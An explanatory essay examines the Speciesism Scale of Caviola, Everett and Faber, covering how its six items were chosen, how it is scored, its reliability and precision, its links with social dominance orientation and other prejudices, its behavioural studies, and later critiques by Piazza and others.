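# The Speciesism Scale of Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019)

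## What is the Speciesism Scale, and how was it built?

The Speciesism Scale is a questionnaire of six statements that measures how far a person gives individuals different moral worth because of their species. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and their score is the average of the six ratings, with higher scores meaning more speciesist. Caviola, Everett and Faber, all at the University of Oxford, introduced the scale in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, which appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* online in March 2018 and in print in June 2019. By then, philosophers had argued about speciesism for nearly fifty years and psychologists had studied attitudes to animals for decades, but psychologists had no properly tested way of measuring speciesism.

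### The word and its two senses

Richard Ryder, then a clinical psychologist at an Oxford hospital, coined "speciesism" in 1970 and used it in a leaflet of about 400 words that he passed around the city (Hopster, 2022, *Science and Speciesism*). Peter Singer, then a graduate student in philosophy at Oxford, contacted Ryder, and in 1975 Singer's book *Animal Liberation* made the word widely known. Singer defined speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Both men used the word to condemn and wanted it to recall "racism". In *Speciesism and Painism*, Ryder (2023) still calls speciesism "an irrational prejudice like racism and sexism".

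In this normative sense, calling a practice speciesist criticises it. Some philosophers include the criticism in the definition. Oscar Horta, who later reviewed the questionnaire's items, defines speciesism as the *unjustified* unfavourable treatment or consideration of beings outside a given species or group of species. A questionnaire can't measure that unless someone first settles what is unjustified. Caviola and colleagues therefore use the word descriptively, for the attitude itself. Someone who thinks that a human matters more than a chimpanzee simply for being human is speciesist in this sense, whether or not she is right. So is someone who ranks dogs above pigs simply because of their species, although neither species is her own.

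Speciesists distribute moral standing unequally. According to *The Grounds of Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a being has moral standing if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. The moral circle is the set of beings that a person or a society treats as deserving moral concern. Singer pictured beings as either inside or outside the circle, while more recent questionnaires such as the *Moral expansiveness short form* measure degrees of concern.

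The word "because" makes the definition difficult to apply, since a person might rank a pig below a human for reasons other than species, such as believing that the pig is less intelligent, cannot take on duties, or feels less. Caviola and colleagues respond with two comparisons. Pigs are at least as intelligent as dogs, yet Western societies farm pigs and pamper dogs. They also expect that most people would put a human with very severe mental disabilities above a chimpanzee, even knowing that the chimpanzee has greater abilities. These cases make it hard to believe that intelligence explains the whole pattern, but they don't establish how much of any one person's attitude depends on species alone. A questionnaire meant to measure this should avoid indirectly asking about intelligence or suffering.

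### What the authors found lacking in earlier questionnaires

The Animal Attitude Scale (Herzog, Betchart and Pittman, 1991) and the Animal Rights Scale (Wuensch, Jenkins and Poteat, 2002) already covered similar ground. East Carolina University's *The Animal Rights Scale* lists all 28 items of the latter and reports an internal consistency of .91, higher than the Speciesism Scale reached in its first sample. Internal consistency is how closely a scale's items agree with one another, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. Items can agree closely without measuring the right thing, however, and Caviola and colleagues objected that both questionnaires asked about animals in general, or about animal rights, and did not explicitly ask whether species by itself makes a moral difference.

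They also objected to items that mix a factual belief with a moral one. One Animal Rights Scale item reads, "Most cosmetics research done on animals is unnecessary and invalid." A toxicologist who thinks the research is scientifically sound but morally abhorrent would have to disagree if she answered honestly about the science, and the scoring would count her as less supportive of animals. A colleague who thinks the tests are worthless but doesn't care about the animals would agree and count as more supportive. Another item, on whether there are "plenty of viable alternatives" to animals in research, is purely factual.

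A subtler fault is that a questionnaire can give different scores to two people who both reject speciesism but hold different moral theories. The Animal Attitude Scale, for example, asks whether medical research on animals is wrong. Suppose a consequentialist and a deontologist both give animals and humans the same moral weight. The consequentialist, who judges actions only by their consequences, may accept an experiment that saves many lives, and would accept it on humans too if the consequences were the same. The deontologist, who believes some actions are forbidden whatever their consequences, rejects the experiment in both cases.

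The remedy is to include a human in the question. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1986) asks whether an experimenter would be willing to use an orphaned human infant if no other experiment could save the lives at stake. Singer argues that an experimenter who would use the animal but not the infant is discriminating by species. One of the scale's six items makes the same kind of comparison between animals and humans.

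Caviola and colleagues based the requirements for their own items on these complaints. The initial pool had to capture speciesism "exclusively and exhaustively", meaning that it had to measure only speciesism and cover all its major forms, including the use of animals for entertainment, food and medical experiments. It also had to include both abstract and concrete statements. Any practice an item described had to be one that most consequentialists and deontologists would judge the same way if they held the same view of species.

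Caviola and colleagues acknowledged that mixing abstract and concrete items was a compromise. Many people agree that species is morally irrelevant but see nothing wrong with hunting for sport. Concrete items reveal that inconsistency, and people without philosophical training find them easier to answer. But concrete items also reintroduce the influence of factual beliefs, since what a person thinks of circuses depends partly on how badly she believes circus animals live. Caviola and colleagues accepted some of this influence to keep the questionnaire usable.

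### The six items and how to score them

The table paraphrases the statements and follows one imaginary respondent through them.

| Statement | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Animals always count for less, morally, than humans | 5 | 5 |
| 2. Humans have a right to use animals "however they want to" | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Keeping animals in circuses to entertain people is acceptable | 3 | 3 |
| 4. Trading animals "like possessions" is acceptable | 4 | 4 |
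| 5. Chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, for example to life or against torture (reversed) | 6 | 2 |
| 6. Medical experiments on animals are acceptable even where we would not do them on any human | 5 | 5 |

In *Speciesism Scale*, their one-page sheet for users, Caviola, Everett and Faber label the seven possible answers from "strongly disagree" (1) through "neither agree nor disagree" (4) to "strongly agree" (7). Disagreeing with item 5 indicates speciesism, so the scorer subtracts that answer from 8, which turns a 6 into a 2. The scorer then adds the six numbers and divides by six, so a total of 21 gives a score of 3.5.

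A score of 3.5 is just below the first sample's mean of 3.64, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 1.25. The respondent is close to average and slightly on the disagreeing side of the midpoint. The score doesn't show that this person thinks animals always count for less than humans and accepts experiments on them, but rejects the idea that humans may treat them as they please. Somebody who answered 3 or 4 to everything could get the same 3.5.

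### Study 1: from 27 statements to six

Caviola and colleagues wrote new statements and adapted others from the two earlier questionnaires. They sent the list to experts, including the philosophers Singer and Horta and the legal scholar Steven Wise, and kept 27 statements after receiving their comments. All three are known for defending animals, so they were well placed to judge whether an item matched the concept, but they may have been less likely to notice wording that a thoughtful defender of speciesism would find unfair.

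The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of 1,122 Americans who took part for 50 cents each, 1,108 finished and passed an attention check. Their mean age was 33, and 41% were women. The mean of 3.64 describes this sample and isn't an estimate of the American average.

The next step was factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which questionnaire items vary together. If people who approve of circuses also tend to approve of trading animals like possessions, and many other items follow the same pattern, a single attitude may underlie all those answers. In the exploratory version used here, the researcher does not decide beforehand which items belong together. The first factor accounted for 34% of the variation in the answers, about as much as nine single items would contribute. The second accounted for 9%, and the next three for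 5.3%, 5.1% and 3.8%. Caviola and colleagues kept two factors and reran the analysis in a form that allowed them to correlate.

Caviola and colleagues interpreted the larger factor as speciesism. An item's loading, usually between −1 and 1, shows how strongly it is associated with a factor. The statement that humans may use animals however they want had the highest loading on this factor (.74). The statement that people should look after pigs just as they do dogs had one of the weakest (−.37), which is negative because agreement indicates less speciesism. The smaller factor contained five items on the ethics of eating animals and animal products, and the statement that eating fish is morally wrong had the highest loading (.82). The two factors correlated at −.35, so people who scored high on speciesism tended to see less wrong with eating animals, but the correlation was weak enough to allow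 many exceptions. The researchers concluded that the factors were distinct attitudes and left out the food items, although they had listed food among the topics to cover.

They then chose ten items from the speciesism factor, looking for high loadings and a range of topics. They left out some items with high loadings because of their wording. For example, the statement that killing animals is acceptable "because they are less intelligent than humans" had the third-highest loading, but it includes a belief about intelligence, which they wanted to keep out of the scale.

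Caviola, Everett and Faber tested the ten items with a confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a model specified in advance reproduces the correlations in the data. Their model assumed that a single attitude lay behind all the answers. To judge the fit, they relied mainly on the comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better the model does than one in which no items correlate. A perfect fit is 1. They required at least .93, but the ten items reached .88.

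Four pairs of items overlapped. Two items concerned entertainment (circuses and sport hunting), two concerned research, two concerned rights, and two were very abstract. Responses to the items in each pair correlated more strongly than a general attitude could explain. Caviola and colleagues removed one item from each pair, and the remaining six had a CFI of .98 and an alpha of .81. For six items of similar spread, that alpha implies an average correlation between items of roughly .4. One of the removed items was the statement that some beings matter more "just because they belong to a certain species", which is close to the definition of speciesism.

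The improvement in fit from .88 to .98 is less impressive than it looks, because all of these analyses, exploratory and confirmatory, used the same 1,108 people. Removing the items that spoil the fit will almost always improve it in those data, and part of the improvement may come from accidents of the sample. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, a primer for health and social researchers, describes the ideal as developing a scale on one sample and testing it on an independent one. With so many respondents, Caviola and colleagues could also have split their sample in half at random, as *The images of psychiatry scale* did for this reason. Opinions differ on how serious the problem is. *Refining and validation of Family Socioeconomic Status Scale (FSESS)* ran both analyses on the same 2,090 people and defends doing so when the sample is large and the structure stable, though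 it too calls independent samples ideal.

The evidence for the six-item structure comes mostly from new data that Caviola and colleagues collected. They recruited another 200 Americans through the same website and kept 187 after exclusions. The CFI was .99. The typical gap between the correlations the model predicts and those in the data (the standardised root mean square residual, which should stay under .08) was .02, down from .07 in the original sample.

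The new sample of 187 people also passed a chi-square test of fit, which the original sample of 1,108 had failed. This adds little evidence, because the test is harder to pass with a larger sample. A model that fitted the new sample exactly as badly as the original would be expected to score about 16.4, just inside the usual cut-off of 16.9. The actual score was 11.9. The small residual is better evidence, and so is a further check on 677 people in Study 2, where the residual was again .02 and the CFI was .98. Three samples therefore support a single factor, and two of them played no part in choosing the items. These results don't establish what the factor is, because factor analysis can show that people's answers are correlated without showing why.

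### Study 2: the same people four weeks later

An attitude should last longer than a passing mood. Caviola and colleagues especially wanted to test this for speciesism because they suspected that it resembles racism and sexism, which are fairly stable in a person. So they measured test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores at two times.

Caviola, Everett and Faber gave the scale to 677 Americans, mixed in with other questions to draw attention away from it, and did not mention a follow-up. Four weeks later they invited everyone back. They had planned for about 30% to return, and 333 (49%) did. The correlation between the two sets of scores was .88.

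The correlation of .88 between the two occasions is about as high as it could be. Random noise in a questionnaire limits how well it can correlate with itself, and alphas of .89 and .90 on the two occasions put that limit at around .895. The correlation may still overstate how stable the scores are, because the half who came back may have been the more careful respondents, and some may have remembered their answers. It also shows only whether people keep the same positions relative to one another, so it would still be .88 if everyone had moved up by half a point. Four weeks is also a short interval for testing an attitude that people may hold for decades.

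Alpha was noticeably higher here than in Study 1, where it was .81. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps people answer the six statements more consistently when they aren't mixed in with 21 others.

### How precise is one person's score?

Reliability can also be used to estimate how precise a single score is. *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* recommends doing this with the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability. The first sample had a standard deviation of 1.25 and an alpha of .81, so the standard error is 1.25 × √0.19, or about 0.55 points.

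A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score. For the respondent in the table, who scored 3.5, it runs from about 2.4 to 4.6. Roughly three-fifths of the first sample would fall inside that range, so we can infer little more from the score than that the respondent neither strongly opposes nor strongly supports speciesism.

Comparing two people is harder still, since both scores contain error. *The Fremantle Back Awareness Questionnaire* uses a formula for changes in a patient's score. By that formula, two scores on the Speciesism Scale have to differ by 1.96 × √2 × 0.55, or about 1.5 points, before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. The retest correlation of .88 gives a smaller figure of 1.2, assuming the same spread of scores. By either figure, somebody who scores 3 and somebody who scores 4 may well hold the same view, and a person who drops from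 4 to 3 after watching a documentary about pigs may not have changed her mind.

The scale measures groups more precisely than individuals, because individual errors largely cancel out in an average. The mean score of 100 people has a standard error of 1.25 ÷ √100, or about 0.13. If the means of two random samples of 100 differ by at least about 0.35 points, chance is an unlikely explanation. A researcher can therefore use the scale to compare meat-eaters with vegetarians, or to test whether speciesism correlates with another attitude across a few hundred people, but it is too imprecise to tell one particular person how speciesist she is.

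## Do the scores go with other prejudices and predict behaviour?

In Study 3, Caviola and colleagues tested whether people who are more speciesist also tend to be more racist and sexist, as Ryder's and Singer's comparison of these prejudices would suggest. They paid 257 Americans on Mechanical Turk a dollar each to complete the Speciesism Scale and nine other measures, and 242 passed an attention check. The scale is precise enough for comparisons across a few hundred people.

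Since Gordon Allport's work in the 1950s, psychologists have held that people who are prejudiced against one group are more likely to be prejudiced against others. In factor analyses, one general factor accounts for 50 to 60% of the variation in different prejudices. If speciesism follows this pattern, people who score high on the Speciesism Scale should also score high on questionnaires that measure prejudice about race, gender and sexual orientation.

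### Study 3: nine correlations

Social dominance orientation (SDO), one of the nine measures, is a person's general preference for hierarchy among groups. People high in SDO agree with statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". The last column of the table shows each correlation after holding SDO constant.

| Measure | Correlation with speciesism | With SDO held constant |
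|---|---|---|
| SDO | .42 | |
| Sexism | .41 | .20 |
| Racism | .32 | .01 |
| Conservatism | .25 | .07 |
| System justification (defending society as it is) | .25 | .15 |
| Homophobia | .17 | .04 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | .14 | −.08 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −.17 | .05 |
| Empathic concern | −.46 | −.31 |

More speciesist people also tended to be more sexist, racist and homophobic, but the links were modest. Speciesism shared 17% of its variation with sexism, 10% with racism and 3% with homophobia (these figures are the squared correlations). The strongest correlation was with empathic concern, the tendency to feel for people in trouble.

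The homophobia result fails the researchers' own standard. Running nine tests makes a false positive more likely, so Caviola and colleagues divided the usual threshold of .05 by nine and required a p-value below .006. They report p < .001 for homophobia in the text, but mark the same correlation only as below .01 in the table. With 242 people, a correlation of .17 gives a p-value of about .008, so the table is right and the result misses the threshold. The correlation with actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to revise one's beliefs, is the same size in the opposite direction, and they report that one as not significant.

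Men scored 3.82 on average and women 2.91, so a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman about 69% of the time. The 14 vegetarians rejected speciesism much more strongly than everyone else. Age, education and income did not correlate significantly with the scores.

### Does a taste for hierarchy explain the link?

To calculate a partial correlation, a researcher predicts each person's speciesism and racism separately from their SDO, then correlates the two sets of prediction errors. Controlling for SDO in this way reduced the correlation between speciesism and racism from .32 to .01. Among people with the same SDO, the more racist ones were no more speciesist than the others.

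The Social Dominance Human-Animal Relations Model, which Dhont, Hodson and Leite proposed in 2016, predicts this pattern. According to the model, people who approve of ranking human groups also approve of ranking humans above animals, and this one preference underlies both ethnic prejudice and speciesism. Caviola and colleagues conclude that their results support the model.

I would put less weight on the drop to .01 than they do, because SDO and racism seem to have overlapped so closely in this sample.

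The formula for the partial correlation is (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)), where a is the correlation between speciesism and racism (.32), b is that between speciesism and SDO (.42), and c is that between racism and SDO. The paper doesn't report c, but the partial correlation comes out at .01 only if c is about .75. Measurement noise alone would keep the racism and SDO questionnaires from correlating much above .84, so they came close to measuring the same thing. Holding SDO constant therefore removes most of what the racism questionnaire measured, leaving little to correlate with speciesism.

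SDO explains the other results less well. When it was held constant, about half of the correlation with sexism remained, as did two-thirds of the correlation with empathic concern, which Caviola and colleagues take as a separate route to rejecting speciesism. Gender may explain some of what remained if the men in the sample were also more sexist and less empathic, but the researchers report no figures with gender held constant.

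A survey taken at one moment also cannot show what causes what. The same numbers would appear if SDO produced both racism and speciesism, or if speciesism encouraged a taste for hierarchy that then encouraged racism. Costello and Hodson do start from animals in their interspecies model of prejudice. They argue that people who see a deep divide between humans and animals can place other people on the animal side of it by likening them to apes or rats. Caviola and colleagues support this model with a 2012 experiment in which pointing out similarities between animals and humans reduced speciesism and raised concern for marginalised people. Study 3 contains no such intervention, so their statement that a general endorsement of hierarchy "drives" these prejudices goes beyond their data.

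### Later tests of the link with prejudice

The correlation with SDO has been replicated. It was .35 in Study 4's new sample of 140 people, and Jaeger (2023) reports in *Prejudice Across Species Lines* that several other teams have found it too. Researchers disagree more about whether SDO explains the link between speciesism and prejudice. Dhont and colleagues found that the link with ethnic prejudice was no longer significant once they controlled for SDO, but Jackson (2019) still found a significant link.

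Study 4 also found almost no correlation (−.04) between speciesism and scores on a questionnaire about attitudes to disabled people. The paper's general discussion leaves this result out. With 140 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.20 to .13, which excludes a correlation as strong as the one with racism. Jackson, however, found that speciesists felt colder towards marginalised groups, including disabled people. The two studies used different measures, which may explain the difference.

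Jaeger thought the earlier evidence had three weaknesses. Nearly all of it came from students or online workers in English-speaking countries. It mostly compared one self-reported attitude with another, so people who wanted to look good could have lowered both scores. It was also unclear whether the link would remain after controlling for background factors such as gender and politics. He used a 2008 survey of 56,759 people in 46 European countries. Respondents who didn't want neighbours of another race agreed more strongly that humans were meant to rule over nature, but only by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, or 0.09 after he controlled for sex, age, education, income, religion and politics.

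In a second dataset, of 1,566 Dutch people, Jaeger compared hostility to immigration with eleven measures concerning meat. All eleven correlations went in the expected direction, and eight stayed significant with similar controls, including the correlations with how often and how much meat people reported eating. The belief that eating conventionally farmed meat is morally acceptable, which is closer to speciesism than a person's diet is, had a correlation of only .09, which did not stay significant. Neither dataset included the Speciesism Scale, so the results do not replicate Study 3, but they support a weak, widespread link between attitudes to people and to animals.

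Ordinary people also expect speciesists to hold other prejudices. Everett, Caviola and colleagues (2019), in *Speciesism, generalized prejudice and perceptions of prejudiced others*, had participants judge a person who was high or low in speciesism, and compared those judgements with ones about racists, sexists and homophobes. Participants thought worse of the speciesist and expected that person to be higher in SDO and more prejudiced in other ways. They also gave less money to speciesists when invited to share their pay, according to Faunalytics' *Prejudice And Speciesism Becoming More Recognizable*, a summary for animal advocates.

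Everett and colleagues suggest that people are intuitively aware of a real connection between speciesism and other prejudices. It's also possible that people who dislike someone for one opinion assume that their other opinions are bad too. The experiments measure how people see speciesists, so they can't add to the evidence on whether speciesists really are more racist.

### Is speciesism therefore a prejudice?

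Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism is a psychological prejudice analogous to others. In *The Psychology of Speciesism*, a blog post about the research, Caviola writes that the philosophers who drew this analogy "were right".

Correlations alone can't establish that speciesism is a prejudice. Conservatism and system justification both correlated more strongly with speciesism than homophobia did, and that doesn't make either of them a prejudice. The argument also needs a definition of prejudice. Caviola and colleagues use a definition that covers any attitude, emotion or behaviour towards a group's members that implies some negativity or antipathy. They think speciesism fits because most people believe that pigs matter less than dogs, feel disgust at rats, and treat these animals accordingly.

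Hopster (2019) points out in *The Speciesism Debate* that not all ethicists accept that speciesism is a prejudice. A commenter on Caviola's post quoted Bernard Williams, who held that people can favour humans without thinking them more important in any absolute sense. In his view, humans are more important *to us*, much as members of a group matter to one another, and he saw no need to justify that. Another commenter replied that racists and nationalists can also describe their attitudes as group loyalty, and that loyalty needs a justification once it leads people to harm outsiders.

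Caviola calls the research purely descriptive but adds that, if racism is wrong and speciesism is psychologically related to it, we might ask whether speciesism is wrong too. This inference is weak because two attitudes can share a psychological source even when only one of them is mistaken. The case against speciesism has to rest on moral argument.

### Study 4: dividing 100 points

In Study 4, Caviola and colleagues examined decisions rather than attitudes. They asked 140 Americans to divide 100 points between the two charities in each of three pairs. In each pair, $10 to either charity would on average spare one individual a day of pain and suffering, so the charities differed only in whom they helped. The researchers then donated $100 in proportion to the answers.

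On average, participants gave humans 68 points and animals 32. They gave humans with severe mental disabilities 72 and chimpanzees 28, and dogs 69 and pigs 31. These averages show that people favoured some species over others, but not whether people who scored higher on the Speciesism Scale did so more.

The researchers used hierarchical regression to predict the division of points. A regression finds the weighted combination of measures that best predicts an outcome. A hierarchical regression adds the measures in steps and records how much more of the variation each step explains. The researchers added speciesism last, so its step counted only the variation that the earlier measures had not already explained.

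| Measures added | Humans or animals | Disabled humans or chimpanzees | Dogs or pigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, age, education, income | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| SDO, empathic concern and other social attitudes | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Beliefs about intelligence and suffering | 11% | 17% | 4% |
| Speciesism | 17% | 7% | 7% |

The scale significantly improved the prediction in all three cases, but the signs in the published table are confusing. Speciesism has a coefficient of −.46 for humans or animals and −.27 for dogs or pigs, but .30 for disabled humans or chimpanzees, which would seem to mean that speciesists gave less to humans in general and more to disabled humans. The other coefficients and the t-tests suggest that the signs differ only because two of the analyses predicted the points for animals and pigs, while the third predicted the points for disabled humans.

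Caviola writes in the blog post that beliefs about intelligence and suffering explain only a small part of people's behaviour and that speciesism is "by far the strongest explanation". This doesn't match the results for disabled humans and chimpanzees, where beliefs added 17% to the explained variation and speciesism added 7%. Beliefs and speciesism may share part of that 17%, but we can't tell how much from the regression.

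In the most interesting of the three comparisons, participants rated chimpanzees as more intelligent than disabled humans (67 against 54 out of 100) but gave them far less. They rated the two about equally capable of suffering (92 and 90, not a significant difference), although Caviola and colleagues later describe participants as knowing that the chimpanzees were more sentient. Intelligence can't explain the preference for disabled humans. Species might, but so might sympathy for the vulnerable or the thought of the person's family. In the comparison of dogs and pigs, by contrast, participants believed that dogs were slightly more intelligent and suffered more.

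Controlling for beliefs also works only as well as the researchers measured them. Participants gave each kind of being a single rating for intelligence, which is only a rough measure of what they believed. Speciesists tended to rate animals as less intelligent and less able to suffer, so speciesism scores may reflect beliefs that the ratings missed. Caviola and colleagues also note that, although they presented the ratings as a biology quiz and asked for accuracy, people's intuitive, less careful impressions of animals may still have influenced the donations.

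The scale did best at predicting gifts to humans or animals, which is unsurprising because its first item is about whether animals always count for less than humans. Predicting gifts to dogs or pigs is a harder test because no item mentions either animal, and the scale added 7% there. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, later gave the preference for pets its own name, "pet speciesism", and described the Speciesism Scale as a measure of "anthropocentric speciesism", the ranking of humans above other animals.

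### Study 5: an envelope and a snack

The points in Study 4 required no sacrifice from participants, so in Study 5 Caviola and colleagues asked for people's time. At a British university, 99 students filled in the Speciesism Scale and several other measures on paper. They were then asked to give a charity feedback on its promotional material, which looked like an unrelated task. Each student could open one of two sealed envelopes. One came from the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for chimpanzees, and the other from Homeless Shelters, which houses people who can't pay their rent.

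The 33 students who chose the chimpanzees had a mean speciesism score of 2.73, and the 66 who chose homeless people had a mean of 3.31. With the other measures held constant, the table gives an odds ratio of 3.43 for each additional point of speciesism, which is a 243% increase in the odds. The text instead says that each point raised the likelihood of helping the human charity by 195%, which would correspond to an odds ratio of 2.95.

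Neither percentage describes a change in probability either. Two-thirds of the students chose the human charity, which is odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 3.43 gives about 6.9 to 1, or a probability of 87%. For a student who starts at 67%, one more point of speciesism raises the probability of choosing the human charity to 87%, which is a large effect but much less than a tripling.

The choice of charity may have inflated the link between scores and behaviour. The fifth item on the scale is about whether chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, and the Nonhuman Rights Project campaigns for those rights. Students who had just agreed with the item could express the same opinion again by picking up the envelope. Using a charity for injured hedgehogs would have been a better test of a general attitude to species.

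Students who chose the chimpanzees were also higher in SDO than the others (2.72 against 2.14) and lower in empathic concern. Caviola and colleagues found this puzzling and advise caution, because the SDO scores were heavily skewed and an online pilot with 51 people had not shown this pattern. The comparison itself may also have contributed to the result. Homeless people have low status, so someone who likes hierarchy has little reason to favour them, and the choice doesn't cleanly test whether people rank humans above animals.

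After the students had collected their £5, the researchers offered them a snack. The 26 who took beef jerky or pork crackling had a mean speciesism score of 3.47, against 2.98 for the 72 who took peanuts or rice crackers (p = .018). When the researchers added the same controls as for the charities, the result was no longer significant (p = .07). They nevertheless say in the abstract that speciesism predicts food choices "above and beyond existing related constructs". A p of .07 doesn't support that claim, although with fewer than 100 students it doesn't show that the link is absent either. The researchers call the snack test exploratory and acknowledge that they didn't record who was vegetarian.

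Caviola and colleagues also acknowledge that students may have guessed the purpose of the study, or wanted to act consistently with the answers they had just given. In Study 4 the order was reversed, so participants could adjust their answers on the scale to match how they had divided the points. Caviola and colleagues suggest that researchers leave a delay between the questionnaire and the task. This is practical because the rank order of scores barely changed over four weeks in their Study 2, so a researcher could measure speciesism a month before the task.

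## Does the scale measure speciesism, or approval of using animals?

In *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism* (2026), Jared Piazza, a psychologist at Lancaster University, argues that the Speciesism Scale mostly measures approval of using animals. A questionnaire can predict behaviour even if it doesn't measure what its name suggests. Piazza's short comment, published in August, replies to one that four other researchers published six months earlier.

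### Piazza's argument

Piazza starts from Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, which holds that equal interests count equally, whoever has them, so a given amount of pain matters as much in a horse as in a person. The principle doesn't require treating the two alike. A slap that hurts a baby may hardly bother a horse, so slapping the baby is worse, but a blow hard enough to cause the horse the same pain would be just as bad. On this definition, people are speciesist if they count a horse's pain for less than equal pain in a person.

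Piazza argues that only the first of the six items comes close to this, and only if respondents take "always count for less" to include cases where the interests are equal. He classes the other five as approval of exploiting animals. That is a little harsh, since the item on medical experiments explicitly contrasts animals with humans, and the item on chimpanzees is about legal rights. But the other three (circuses, trade, and using animals however we want) don't compare animals with humans. Someone could reject all three and still believe that a person's pain matters ten times as much as equal pain in a pig.

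If speciesism is one cause of exploitation, researchers have to measure the two separately to find out how important a cause it is. If people with high scores on the scale also support factory farming, the correlation may only mean that people who approve of some uses of animals approve of others, since half of the items are about approving of other uses. Piazza's concern is partly practical, because advocates can't tell from such a result how much effort to put into changing people's views about species.

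Caviola and colleagues' original pool included the statement that reducing animals' pain is morally as important as reducing humans' pain, which would have met Piazza's standard almost exactly. They don't explain why they left it out, although its loading on the speciesism factor (−.58) was slightly stronger than those of two items they kept (.55 for trading animals and −.53 for chimpanzees' rights). The loading also shows that answers about equality and use tend to correlate. That doesn't refute Piazza, because they would also correlate if one attitude caused the other.

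### Is it different from the Animal Attitude Scale?

A new scale needs evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that it measures something existing scales do not. The obvious comparison is with the Animal Attitude Scale (AAS), which covers approval of the ways humans use animals. Caviola and colleagues did not include it among the nine measures in Study 3.

Piazza relies on a Spanish adaptation of both questionnaires that Suárez-Yera and colleagues published in 2021. He describes the correlations between them as very high but gives no figures. In a 2020 thesis on adapting the same questionnaires, *Conceptualización y Medida del Especismo en el Contexto Español*, Suárez Yera gave them to 215 people and described the correlations as high, significant and in the expected direction, also without figures. Suárez Yera treated both questionnaires as measures of the general attitude to animals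 and so saw their agreement as support for them, while Piazza takes it as a sign that the second is redundant.

Two questionnaires on such close subjects should correlate to some extent, so the size of the correlation matters here. Measurement noise limits the correlation to about the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities.

In a separate Spanish study, *Reactions against Farm Animal Abuse*, Vera, Ruiz and Martín (2023) gave 457 people their own translations of both scales and found a correlation of −.54. It is negative because high AAS scores mean a favourable attitude to animals. The alphas were .84 for the AAS and .77 for the Speciesism Scale, so measurement error would limit the correlation to about .80 in size. The observed correlation was two-thirds of that. Their other reliability estimate for the Speciesism Scale (.61) lowers the limit, and the correlation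 was three-quarters of the lower figure. On either estimate, the two scales overlap heavily but are not interchangeable.

This is some evidence against Piazza, though the sample may have lowered the correlation. Nearly three-quarters of the participants were women, and the average AAS score was 7.6 out of 10. When most people in a sample hold similar attitudes, their scores vary less, and two questionnaires tend to correlate less strongly.

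Vera and colleagues also asked participants to judge ten cases of farm animal abuse, such as goats locked in a corral without food or water. The AAS predicted these judgements better than the Speciesism Scale did (.42 against −.29), and the final regression included the AAS but not the Speciesism Scale. In *What Makes Us React to the Abuse of Pets, Protected Animals*, Ruiz, Vera and colleagues (2025) expected both speciesism and attitudes to animals to shape people's personal norms about abuse. They studied 624 people in Tenerife, and the predictors they list as confirmed include attitudes but not speciesism.

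These results count against explaining reactions to cruelty by speciesism. They don't show whether the scale is redundant, because the weaker of two overlapping predictors drops out of a regression whether it measures the same thing less well or measures a different thing that matters less.

### A narrower measure or a broader one

Schenk, Agranov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, wrote the comment that Piazza was answering. They worry that psychologists treat different things as the same because all of them go by the name "speciesism". Studies differ, they argue, in three respects:

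- **The target.** Some studies concern animals in general, others only one or two species, usually pets or farm animals.
- **The comparison.** Most studies compare humans with animals, and few compare animals with one another.
- **The form of discrimination.** A person may give some animals less moral worth, or support practices that harm them, or both.

They suggest that future researchers develop a measure that covers all of this. The Speciesism Scale covers only part of it. Five of its six items are about animals in general and the other is about chimpanzees, so no item compares two kinds of animal. The scale also averages all the items into a single score, which combines beliefs about moral worth with support for harmful practices.

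Piazza agrees that psychologists use the word "speciesism" for many things, but he calls this "concept creep" and thinks measurement should go back to Singer's definition. The disagreement is partly about the word, and it would shrink further if a broad measure scored its parts separately. Schenk and colleagues themselves point out that people may rank humans above animals and still oppose exploiting animals, and that some interventions reduce harmful behaviour without changing speciesist views. Both observations are reasons not to combine the parts into a single score.

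Parts of both proposals already exist. In *Some animals are more equal than others*, Bradley, Mennie and colleagues (2020) tested a questionnaire with 483 people. It varies both the species and the purpose for which humans use it. Overall scores correlated highly with the AAS, so the questionnaire measures approval of use in more detail but doesn't separate that approval from moral worth. For Piazza's proposal, *Classic Psychedelics and Human–Animal Relations* used five items (α = .87), including whether animal and human suffering are equally important and whether human interests should always come first in a conflict.

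Such items are hard to write. Piazza suggests asking whether it is worse for fishing companies to kill whales than sharks. Someone might agree because she thinks whales suffer more, which is a judgement about unequal interests rather than species. He also approves of an older item saying that an animal's life is not of equal value to a human's. Singer could agree with it, since he has argued that the life of a being who plans for the future can be more valuable, whatever its species. The principle of equal consideration is easiest to apply to pain, but these items are about killing and the value of a life.

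### The items against their authors' own requirements

The final scale has no item on food, which Caviola and colleagues had named as a core area. They suggest that people may reject speciesism in the abstract, or when doing so requires no sacrifice, but make an exception for what they eat. They also advise against using the leftover food items as a separate scale, because there are few of them and the answers are skewed. Without a food item, a person who opposes circuses and the animal trade but eats meat every day can score close to 1. The omission is also a problem for Piazza's reading, because a measure of approval of using animals should cover farming.

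The circus item conflicts with their requirements more directly. Caviola and colleagues admitted that answers about circuses depend partly on factual beliefs, but they contradicted this at the end of Study 1 by concluding that no item on the scale brings in such beliefs. Someone who thinks circus animals enjoy performing might answer 7, but 1 if she thought they suffered, and this difference alone would raise her average by a full point. A documentary about circuses could therefore lower viewers' scores without changing their moral views.

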